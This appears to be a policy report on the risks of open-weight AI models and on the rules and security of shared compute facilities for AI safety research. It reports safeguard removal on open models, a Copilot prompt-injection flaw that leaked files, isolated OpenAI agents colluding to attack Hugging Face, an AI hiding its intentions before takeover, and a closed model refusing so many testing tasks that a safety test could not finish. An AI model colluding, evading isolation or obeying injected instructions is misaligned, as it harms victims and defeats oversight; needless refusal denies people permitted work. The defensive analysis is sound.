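Lambert also thinks, more broadly, that open models help balance attack and defence. The standard example is Hugging Face, which investigated its own breach with GLM-5.2 after closed American models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Companies are also building defensive tools on open weights. The Next Web mentions two from the same week: Cisco's Antares models, which look for flaws in code, and Mistral's Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

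Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, says Delangue's claim is overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was set, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. The lack of refusals appeals to defenders as well as attackers, because a security team investigating a break-in has to ask the same questions as the person who broke in.

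Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives a deeper reason for Papadatos's view, citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose agent crashes the target's server loses an hour, but a hospital whose agent switches off the wrong machine while changing settings on its own network may harm a patient. Hospitals therefore need approvals, tests and somebody to take responsibility, and a better model doesn't speed up any of these. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

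Hugging Face did benefit from open weights, but few victims employ people who can run a large model at short notice and judge its answers. A small firm would be more likely to benefit through a product that someone else had built on an open model. The benefit also depends on closed models refusing defenders' requests. If OpenAI and Anthropic could quickly verify that a customer was responding to a break-in, and then relaxed their filters, defenders would need open weights less. Those who don't want to ask a company's permission during an emergency would still prefer to have their own copy of a model.

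### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraudsters use models to persuade their victims, but the later steps of a fraud have changed little. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call where all the senior colleagues were convincing fakes, and afterwards sent about $25 million to the fraudsters. The fakes overcame the employee's suspicion, but the money still had to go through banks, in 15 transfers to five accounts. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would have given the company another chance to stop the fraud, however good the video was.

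Sexual deepfakes have a much shorter chain. The person making one needs some photographs of the victim, which are often on social media, and a model that will produce the image. No bank, laboratory or security team stands in the way. The image does harm as soon as it reaches the victim's classmates or colleagues, and its maker may be one of them.

Researchers can trace deepfakes of real people to open weights more directly than any other harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. The variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and 96 per cent of them depicted women. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The models supplied what most offenders lacked, because a convincing fake had previously taken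 hours of work and skill with image-editing software.

A closed model can do the same damage if its owner allows it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature after governments objected, but nobody can restrict the open-weight variants that people have already downloaded.

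The steps after the image is created are therefore more promising to control. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim complains. Websites that share models can also make the tools harder to find. Civitai, which hosted many of the variants, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban might stop a teenager acting on impulse, though a determined person can still find copies elsewhere.

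### What laboratory work demands

A biological attack takes the most steps, many of them in a laboratory. The attacker has to keep living material uncontaminated for weeks, handle tiny volumes accurately and notice when an experiment has failed, while avoiding infection and attention. A model can give advice at every step but can't do the physical work.

Early studies tested whether models helped people plan. RAND had teams draft plans for an attack and reported in 2024 that those with a language model did no better than those with only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance.

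Newer models help much more with problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on such biology problems as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on most of the tests for which the researchers had experts' scores.

The same advantage mostly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the novices attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

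This result is somewhat reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from a quarter less likely to well over twice as likely. The models also date from mid-2025, and open models have since overtaken them. On the other hand, the novices had a working laboratory and legal supplies, which an attacker would have to arrange in secret.

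Some researchers think practical skill is a weaker barrier than this trial implies. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that much of what scientists call hands-on knowledge can be put into words, and that models can already explain it. One of the models they tested was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites their paper as a reason to think the danger may be greater than earlier studies found, but stresses that any estimate is very uncertain. It also cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security that models could help people work out why an experiment failed. But the bench trial is more relevant here, because it measured whether beginners could act on the advice, while Brent and McKelvey judged the advice's quality.

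Open weights remove one obstacle that closed models keep, the refusal of harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, so a novice using it doesn't need to disguise a question. The later steps don't depend on the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whichever model the customer consulted.

Terrorists may find models more useful outside the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses, because models make persuasive text and video so easy to produce. It predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

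### The case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that if most harms grow gradually, a government might reasonably wait for the first serious one before restricting open models. He worries about AI taking control from humans and expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but doesn't want to campaign against them now.

Alexander argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact once one begins. Campaigning for early action is therefore hard, and worthwhile only if waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking does not, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, the public would panic, and governments would ban open weights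 long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are the harder case. Alexander notes that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody, and argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first successful attack would then be small, perhaps killing two people with anthrax letters, and governments would react to it. Alexander raises the main objection, that these attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that a small one might not happen before a large one. Alexander answers that better models would also encourage more people to try, and that hacking would alarm governments first in any case.

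Alexander thinks open weights could decide whether people own the AI they rely on or merely borrow it from a few companies. Waiting before banning open weights also preserves the chance of ownership, which an early ban would give up needlessly if defenders turned out to cope better than expected.

However, the plan depends on a late ban working. A government that bans open weights after an attack stops future releases, but everyone keeps the model that caused the alarm. This may be tolerable for hacking, because software makers fix the flaws that an old model can find, which makes it less useful to attackers. Alexander's argument is much weaker for biology, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed as quickly, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2027 could still do so in 2037.

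It also assumes that people will recognise the foreshock. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a reasonable candidate, and governments did not respond with a ban. The American export rule that took effect on 19 November still lets anyone publish weights without a licence. The FBI and the NCSC mostly told organisations to improve their basic security, which was sensible advice given how the attackers got in. Because the attacks had several causes, nobody could say with confidence that open weights were to blame, and it may be just as hard to tell with the next attacks.

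### Forecasts that events can settle

A few people have made predictions precise enough to check. In spring 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel estimated a 14 per cent chance, with a range from 5 to 25, that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. The Binance theft, at about $6.3 billion, is well below that threshold. Because the forecast covers attacks of every kind, even a clear result would be weak evidence about open models.

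In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that a major terrorist attack has already happened with AI's help. They work backwards to examine how mistakes by governments, the companies that build models and the platforms that distribute them could have allowed it. The paper sets out two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may happen.

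Nobody can score the nine predictions yet. ARTEX's known users are criminals and state-backed hackers, so the autumn's attacks don't count as terrorism. Even after a terrorist attack, scoring the predictions would take evidence that investigators rarely publish, including which model the attackers used, whether they ran it themselves, and which step they could not have managed without it.

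## Shared compute for safety research: existing facilities and their rules

Researchers who study these dangers need much the same things as an attacker, namely the weights of a capable open model and enough chips to run it. The weights are free to download, but the chips are expensive, so charities, governments and companies lend them to outside researchers, and each lender has to decide which researchers to trust with them.

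### Why researchers borrow chips

Some safety research doesn't need a model's weights. On its *compute cluster* page, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American charity that lends out chips, describes some of the projects it has supported. In one, researchers built a lie detector that asks a language model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. They could do this through an ordinary account with a closed service.

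Studying how a model produces a lie requires more access. A researcher records the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it answers, looks for a pattern that accompanies lying, and alters those numbers to see whether the answer changes. To do this, the researcher has to run the weights with their own software, which closed services don't normally allow.

When a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge, fine-tuning can also show whether the knowledge is missing or only suppressed, which ordinary testing can't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests training the model as an attacker would. If the knowledge comes back easily, the safeguards had only suppressed it.

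The largest open models are expensive to study in this way. At 16 bits per weight, the full GLM-5.3 needs three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. At the 2024 prices that Sastry and colleagues used, renting them would cost about $97,000 a month. Studying smaller models, as *Deep Ignorance* did, costs less, but the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

### A charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster is free to use. In 2025 it had 256 A100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. It now has 80, in ten servers from Oracle's cloud service, according to its user documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*. These chips have enough memory to hold four copies of the full GLM-5.3 at 16 bits per weight. Fine-tuning every weight of that model by the usual method would take nearly twice the cluster's memory, but methods that train a small number of added weights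 would fit.

Access was difficult to get even when the cluster was larger. At that time, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. A now-closed CAIS form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was primarily for professors because capacity was limited.

Under the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, staff must approve each project in advance, and it must focus on the safety of machine learning. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without further approval. To keep access, the lead researcher must report on progress three times a year, after major conference deadlines. Anyone who uses the chips for anything but the approved research faces temporary or permanent suspension.

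CAIS also excludes work that improves AI's general capabilities, such as its reasoning or its accuracy on typical tasks, even if greater capability would make models safer. CAIS is guarding against researchers using chips meant for safety to speed up AI progress. The more realistic risk is that a researcher uses the cluster to develop a better training method, which large companies then apply on their own machines. Somebody secretly training a frontier model is hardly a concern, since all 80 chips at full speed would need more than a century to perform 10²⁶ operations.

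This rule is hard to apply in borderline cases, because a technique for understanding a model's mistakes may also help its developer correct them and sell a better model. CAIS staff decide these cases. CAIS also relies heavily on the lead researchers, who choose their first collaborators and report on their own projects. The policies do not describe any inspection of what users run between reviews.

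CAIS normally stops any job on its cluster after 48 hours. This limit helps share scarce chips but does little for security. Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox all finished within that time, and any one of the cluster's ten servers could run a compressed copy of the model used in those attacks.

### Britain's national supercomputers

The British government's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is much larger and isn't reserved for safety research. Its two main machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). Universities, public researchers and small companies can apply, provided they do the work in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The government plans to expand the programme's capacity at least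 twentyfold by 2030.

Awards are measured in GPU hours, meaning one chip working for one hour. A first-time user can get up to 10,000 and a small company up to 20,000, to use within three months. The largest awards, for national science projects, run to a million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Even at full speed, a million GPU hours would provide less than 4 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's reporting threshold. Misusing a finished model takes far less compute. A first-time user's 10,000 hours would cover 26 attempts like Epoch AI's, each using eight chips for 48 hours.

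The programme therefore has to rely on knowing its users. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes how the online system handles applications. Applicants supply information for compliance checks. The body awarding the computing time assesses the application, the organisation that owns the capacity approves it, and the university running the machine makes its own checks before granting access. Officials can audit records of the approval, the terms of access and the university's logs. This process goes further than the know-your-customer checks proposed for commercial clouds, because reviewers see a description of the research as well as a name.

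Bristol also wants researchers to go from an idea to a working account in days instead of months, and once a project has approval, software sets up the account in seconds. Alam reported in February 2026 that the system had handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users since July 2025, or more than 100 new projects a month. This speed helps researchers but puts pressure on the people checking applications, and an applicant with a plausible project and a dishonest purpose would look much like the others.

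Users of Isambard-AI must also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which cover an older kind of supercomputer at Bristol too. Many of the terms would suit any large shared computer. Users may not send spam or malicious software, impersonate others, share accounts, interfere with other people's work or use the machine for crimes such as fraud and terrorism. They must keep passwords secret and report any leak. If an intruder gets in, the institution that holds the account is responsible for what the intruder does.

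Users must also comply with British and American export controls, and with British principles for protecting research from hostile states. They may exchange data only with locations they declared in advance and the authorities approved. The terms ban commercial use, though small companies can apply for time to develop products before they go on sale.

If Bristol suspects a problem, it can do more than CAIS's policies describe. It can stop a running program, slow or halt a data transfer, suspend a user and pass details of the project to the government. These powers help only after somebody has noticed something wrong.

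### NVIDIA's pledge

On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA promised $250 million of compute over five years for research in the UK on making AI agents safe and secure. *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (webindia123, 2026) is a news agency's account of the company's statement. Most of the $50 million a year is for the wider research community. The rest goes to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, works on new designs for open-source AI.

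The researchers will get computing time but no money. At the same 2024 rental prices, $50 million a year would rent about 1,000 chips year-round. That is more than ten times as many as CAIS has, but less than a fifth as many as Isambard-AI. The true number could be quite different, because chip prices change and it isn't clear how NVIDIA values the computing time it gives away.

NVIDIA will provide the chips through cloud companies in the UK, but it had not chosen the companies or settled the terms when it made the announcement, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). The government is separately giving BOLD and SOFAIR up to £60 million over six years. A week after the announcement, Imperial had still not said which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo,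 2026) in the college's student newspaper. The cloud companies may therefore set some of the rules on who can use the chips and for what.

The planned research includes the security of open models, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Radar Digital adds that researchers will test threats in controlled environments and work with OpenShell and Sentry, two NVIDIA technologies. NVIDIA would gain commercially if the research made businesses more willing to run AI agents on its chips. It has less reason to fund work that might conclude agents are too dangerous to sell, though that doesn't make the planned research less useful.

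NVIDIA also disagrees with CAIS about what counts as safety research. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) that "AI capability and safety must advance together." CAIS would probably turn down some of what BOLD and SOFAIR do, because better learning methods improve general capability. People who agree with Huang think that researchers have to build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. CAIS's rule makes more sense to those who think that companies already spend plenty on capabilities and that a charity should use its few chips for work those companies neglect.

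### Credits and local machines

Some researchers can get smaller amounts of computing from a company or a charity without joining a national programme. In August 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, announced grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models. The company had recently published two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

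Some of the suggested projects involve attacking a model's safeguards. Thinking Machines wants researchers to find training methods that make safeguards hard to remove, which researchers can test only by trying to remove them. It also asks how much damage a motivated attacker could do to the safeguards with a given amount of time and data. Other suggestions are defensive, such as fine-tuning a model to be better at repairing software without making it much better at breaking into it. Vonk estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200, so a full grant would pay for about 40 such removals.

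Thinking Machines controls the servers that do the fine-tuning, so it is better placed to notice abuse than a company that only rents out chips. The service suits experiments on training but is less suitable for recording a model's internal activity, which usually requires control of the software that runs the model.

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, offers grants, office space and private local computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. At most, $100,000 would pay for about a month on the three servers that GLM-5.3 needs. Foresight's staff review each proposal and send strong ones to technical advisers. Foresight judges proposals partly on whether they could reduce existential risks from AI, and strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub in person.

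Foresight worries most that a few organisations will control computing, talent and decisions about AI. It wants to fund, among other things, computing that individuals or communities own and control themselves. Bristol's central operator can watch users and cut them off as a safeguard, but Foresight considers such an operator part of the danger.

### Gaps in the written rules

CAIS and Bristol have published the most detailed rules, and the two sets cover different dangers.

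| Danger | CAIS policies | Isambard-AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the approved project | Suspension | Suspension or loss of access |
| Research that speeds up AI in general | Not allowed | No rule |
| Account sharing and stolen passwords | No specific rule | No sharing; users must report leaks |
| Malicious software and fraud | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Access by hostile states | No specific rule | Export controls and approved data locations |
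| Release of a model without its safeguards | No rule | No specific rule |

An attack would also break CAIS's rules, since staff would never approve one as a safety project. But approving topics does little to stop somebody whose approved work closely resembles an attack. CAIS supported a project in which Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests. The project produced the kind of model a criminal would want, but it was also valuable because it showed how little protection the safeguards on a published model gave, and people discussed it in the US Congress.

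Neither set of rules specifically covers what researchers may do afterwards with a model stripped of its safeguards. Bristol's terms cover any software, data and results that users put on the machine or produce there, which includes an altered model, but the university claims no rights over it. The export-control duty does little to restrict its release, because the American rules let anyone publish weights without a licence. The terms also require users to share the useful results of their research with the public. The university could reasonably decide that a model without safeguards isn't a useful result, but the clause makes no exception for dangerous results.

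This gap matters little if others have already published a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, because one more copy from a university adds almost nothing to the risk. It matters more if researchers go further than attackers have, for example by training a model to be as good as possible at hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss on its own machines. A university team that did the same on a shared cluster would end up with a more dangerous model than the one it downloaded.

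The ban on malicious software creates the opposite problem for honest researchers, because testing whether a model can build exploits will produce working malicious code on the machine. The terms forbid "sending" such software, which arguably leaves room for a contained experiment, but they include no procedure for getting permission. A cautious researcher might drop the project or do it somewhere with fewer checks.

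The rules also barely address AI agents that do something their users didn't intend. Bristol holds an institution responsible for everything that happens under its account and can stop any program, which would cover an agent that started attacking other users' files. But neither CAIS's policies nor Bristol's terms specifically require researchers to isolate an agent before testing it, although both organisations lend chips to people who may be studying how agents misbehave.

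## Which threats a shared facility has to be built against

A cluster that runs only published models has no secret weights to steal. Its operators still have to protect the computing time, users' data, and some research outputs, such as a model altered to test how dangerous it could become. If the cluster also hosts a closed model, theft of that model becomes the most serious threat, and the operators have to defend against states as well as careless users and ordinary criminals.

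AI agents under test can themselves be the threat. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How the risk depends on access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied the risks of a developer letting outsiders test a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows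 six of the eight risks, with a dash where there is no rating.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Use for harm | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and internal activity, to read | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Weights and internal activity, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
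| Settings | – | Low | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access. A user with this permission can remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger that affects everyone who uses the model later. Asking the model questions and seeing its test results are the least dangerous kinds overall, though a leaked list of a model's weaknesses can still help an attacker.

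The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they cover only closed models. Google supported the work. For a cluster that holds only published models, the theft column no longer matters, and neither does most of the tampering column, because anyone can already alter their own copy. A vandal could still spoil a copy that many projects share, but operators can easily detect that by comparing the file with the original.

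The last two columns apply to any cluster. Hurel and colleagues rate both high for computing infrastructure, where they consider unauthorised access hardest to detect and revoke.

### A user who diverts an allocation

The people most likely to misuse a facility's chips are its authorized users. A researcher might run jobs for a start-up on the side, lend their account to a friend, or do work the facility would not have approved. A few might want to attack somebody, but a shared facility is a poor place to do it because the operators know each user's name, employer and research plan. An attacker could reveal less by renting chips elsewhere, or use a stranger's unprotected server for free.

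A first-time user of Britain's national machines can get 10,000 chip-hours, which would save them about $56,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Sastry and colleagues used.

Operators can limit this kind of misuse without reading anyone's work. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a service at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in which each project has its own quota. Each request to a shared model includes a key identifying the user or application, and administrators can restrict each key's model access, number of requests and spending. An operator can then compare a project's use with its plan. For example, a team approved to study a model with 8 billion weights has no obvious reason to use 64 chips continuously for a month.

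Screening users' prompts would catch more misuse, but it works badly at a facility for safety research. Researchers testing a model's refusals send the same requests as criminals, often thousands of times, so a filter would mostly flag legitimate projects.

Quotas hinder researchers little as long as they can change their approved plans quickly. If an amendment takes six weeks, researchers will start working outside their approval, and the operators will find it harder to tell them from people with worse intentions.

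### A stolen account

A thief with a researcher's login can use the same chips without giving a name. The likely thief is a criminal who resells computing time or wants to run models at somebody else's expense. Such a criminal has plenty of other targets, but a research cluster stands out for its size. All 128 chips of a medium-sized cluster would be worth about $17,000 a day at the same rental prices, although users would soon notice if none were available. The theft of eight chips' computing time over a holiday weekend is easier to miss, and Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox took no longer than that.

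The thief also gets the account's files, which may matter more than access to the chips. Someone who only wants to run GLM-5.3 can use other hardware, but the files may include a team's unpublished results that aren't stored anywhere else.

A physical security key at login stops most password theft, but programs often connect with digital tokens instead. Hurel and colleagues describe how thieves in 2025 stole the tokens that linked a chatbot from the software company Salesloft to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of data. Researchers rely on similar tokens to run jobs overnight. Operators can make the tokens expire within a day or so and close each account automatically when its project ends.

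Operators can also watch for unusual behaviour. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a proposal for protecting data about dangerous viruses, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) suggest flagging a login from an unexpected country or a sudden surge in downloads, neither of which requires anyone to read the content. They warn that operators lack good records of normal behaviour, so false alarms are likely. Researchers are especially hard to predict, because they may do nothing for a month and then use every chip they can get before a conference deadline. Responding to an alarm by blocking new jobs and phoning the user does much less damage than killing a running experiment.

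### Leakage between users

People who share a cluster may be able to see each other's work. This usually happens because someone accidentally sets the wrong permissions on a folder, but a rival or a spy could also gain access deliberately.

A user who copies another user's files at a shared facility can do more harm than they could elsewhere. The facility may hold the only copy of a hospital's records outside the hospital. A private set of test questions loses its value once a developer has seen it. A project like Epoch AI's may have a working attack on a browser flaw that the browser's maker has not yet fixed, and another user who copied it would avoid spending the $100,000 or so that Epoch AI spent developing it.

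The Swiss centre gives each project an isolated space and limits members' permissions to their own project. The supercomputer's servers have no disks, so an operator who restarts one between projects can be fairly confident that nothing remains on it. Keeping projects on separate servers can leave chips idle, because a project that needs two chips may have to occupy a whole server of eight if nobody else can safely share it.

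AI assistants need the same access limits as people. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant send out private files. Hidden instructions could likewise make a research agent that can read two projects' folders carry data from one to the other, so the agent should have only the permissions of the project it is working on.

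### The Five Safes

Separating users from each other doesn't stop an authorised user from leaking the data. Health researchers deal with this by using trusted research environments, secure systems in which approved people analyse records without taking copies away. Operators commonly organise the rules under five headings, the Five Safes. Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an open model on hospital scans:

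1. Safe people: the operator confirms who the team members are, trains them to handle the data and signs an agreement with their university.
2. Safe projects: a committee checks that the work serves the public and that the scans are necessary for it.
3. Safe data: the hospital removes patients' names and sends only the scans and the few other details that the project needs.
4. Safe settings: the team's code runs in an isolated part of the cluster that nobody can reach from the internet, and the operator controls which software the team can install.
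5. Safe outputs: somebody outside the team checks the results before they leave. The trained model counts as a result, because it may have memorised some of the scans.

The approach is flexible because the five parts compensate for each other. According to DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, tightening one part may let an operator relax another without increasing the risk. If nothing can leave without a check, for example, the operator may not need to know as much about each person who comes in.

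DARE UK's *TREvolution and TRE Adopters Launch* (2025) lists several problems with trusted research environments: high set-up and running costs, slow and complicated access, and a poor fit with some kinds of research, including AI. Bloomfield and colleagues point to health services that have made the approach work at scale, but acknowledge that none of them involved large AI training runs.

A British project called FRIDGE is trying to fill that gap. O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, observes that trusted research environments and supercomputers are generally separate systems. The project therefore extends the rules of an existing environment to an isolated part of a supercomputer. According to DARE UK's *Research Exemplars*, a follow-on project will connect environments at the Alan Turing Institute and King's College London to the Dawn and Isambard-AI supercomputers to study heart scans, brain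 scans and breast cancer.

Only some projects at a facility for safety research would need this treatment. For example, a team that uses invented sentences to study how a published model represents lies has no sensitive data to protect.

### Dangerous results leaving the site

Safety researchers sometimes make a model more dangerous to measure how dangerous it can get. The person most likely to release such a model is an honest researcher who publishes it so that others can check the work. A dishonest team member or a thief could also take it.

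One more copy of a model whose refusals have been removed adds little risk, but a model with a new ability can add a lot. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of them then trained it on human viruses, after which it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape people's immunity. That ability could help someone design vaccines or a worse virus. Virus sequences are widely available, so a capable attacker could repeat the work, but a less capable one would benefit a great deal from a finished model.

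Bloomfield and colleagues would ban exporting the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data, and would have output checkers look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. A facility could apply the same idea more widely by deciding, when it approves a project, which products have to stay, and letting everything else leave without a check. The products that stay might include working exploits for unpatched flaws and models trained to be as good as possible at hacking.

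Limits on outgoing data are much less useful here than for secret weights. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a connection capped at 1 megabit a second would take three months, but somebody who has altered a published model needs to take away only the changes, because the rest is free to download. Suppose a researcher adapts the full GLM-5.3, which has 750 billion weights, by training added weights equal to 0.1 per cent of that number. At 16 bits each, these take up 1.5 gigabytes and would pass through the same connection in under three and a half hours. The training examples would be even smaller.

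A person therefore has to check what leaves, which can delay publication by days or weeks and makes results harder to reproduce. The facility can reduce the second problem by letting other teams run the altered model on the cluster, so they can verify a finding without taking the weights off it.

### Theft of hosted weights

States, and employees working for them, would have a reason to target a university cluster if it held a closed model. They would gain most from a model its developer has not released, because they could not get it anywhere else.

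A thief who wants the model will look for the least protected copy. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels, so a facility with weaker defences than theirs would be an easier target. A facility that matched the developer's security would still leave the weights exposed to the best state hackers.

Hurel and colleagues recommend using systems that block exports, recording every session, screening staff for security, and requiring testers by contract to destroy data afterwards. They divide responsibility between the developer and the tester. A shared facility adds a third organisation, which runs the machines and employs the people with the most access to them. The three would have to agree on who watches for intruders and who can shut the system down.

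The simplest protection is to keep the weights with the developer and have researchers work on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies show their most sensitive information to a few auditors on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This arrangement suits a formal audit better than open-ended research, because the company controls the building and the timetable.

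The developer may also see the test questions and train its next model on them, even by accident, in which case the model's score means little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Trask and colleagues' solution is a secure enclave, which uses the confidential computing that Heim and colleagues suggested for cloud companies. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and neither sees what the other has provided. It works as follows:

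1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine one.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave and signs it. The developer and the tester each compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to run. If a single line has changed, the fingerprints won't match.
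4. Both sides send their material to the enclave in encrypted form. They can develop their code beforehand using a fake model or fake questions.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. If some of it is secret, the enclave can check that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

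The guarantee depends on the chip's secrets staying secret, and on the manufacturer and the cloud company not working together to cheat.

Early versions were very slow. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in one of Amazon's enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave handled fewer than two tokens a second, and the graphics chip handled about 200. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor. The larger factor was that Amazon's enclave couldn't use a graphics chip.

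Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, used one in 2026 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, in two trials. In one, the auditing nonprofit AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, which had never given them to any model. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions. A 2024 pilot with the British institute and Anthropic had used only five questions and GPT-2, an old public model. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from Nvidia, the chip's maker, that the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computation.

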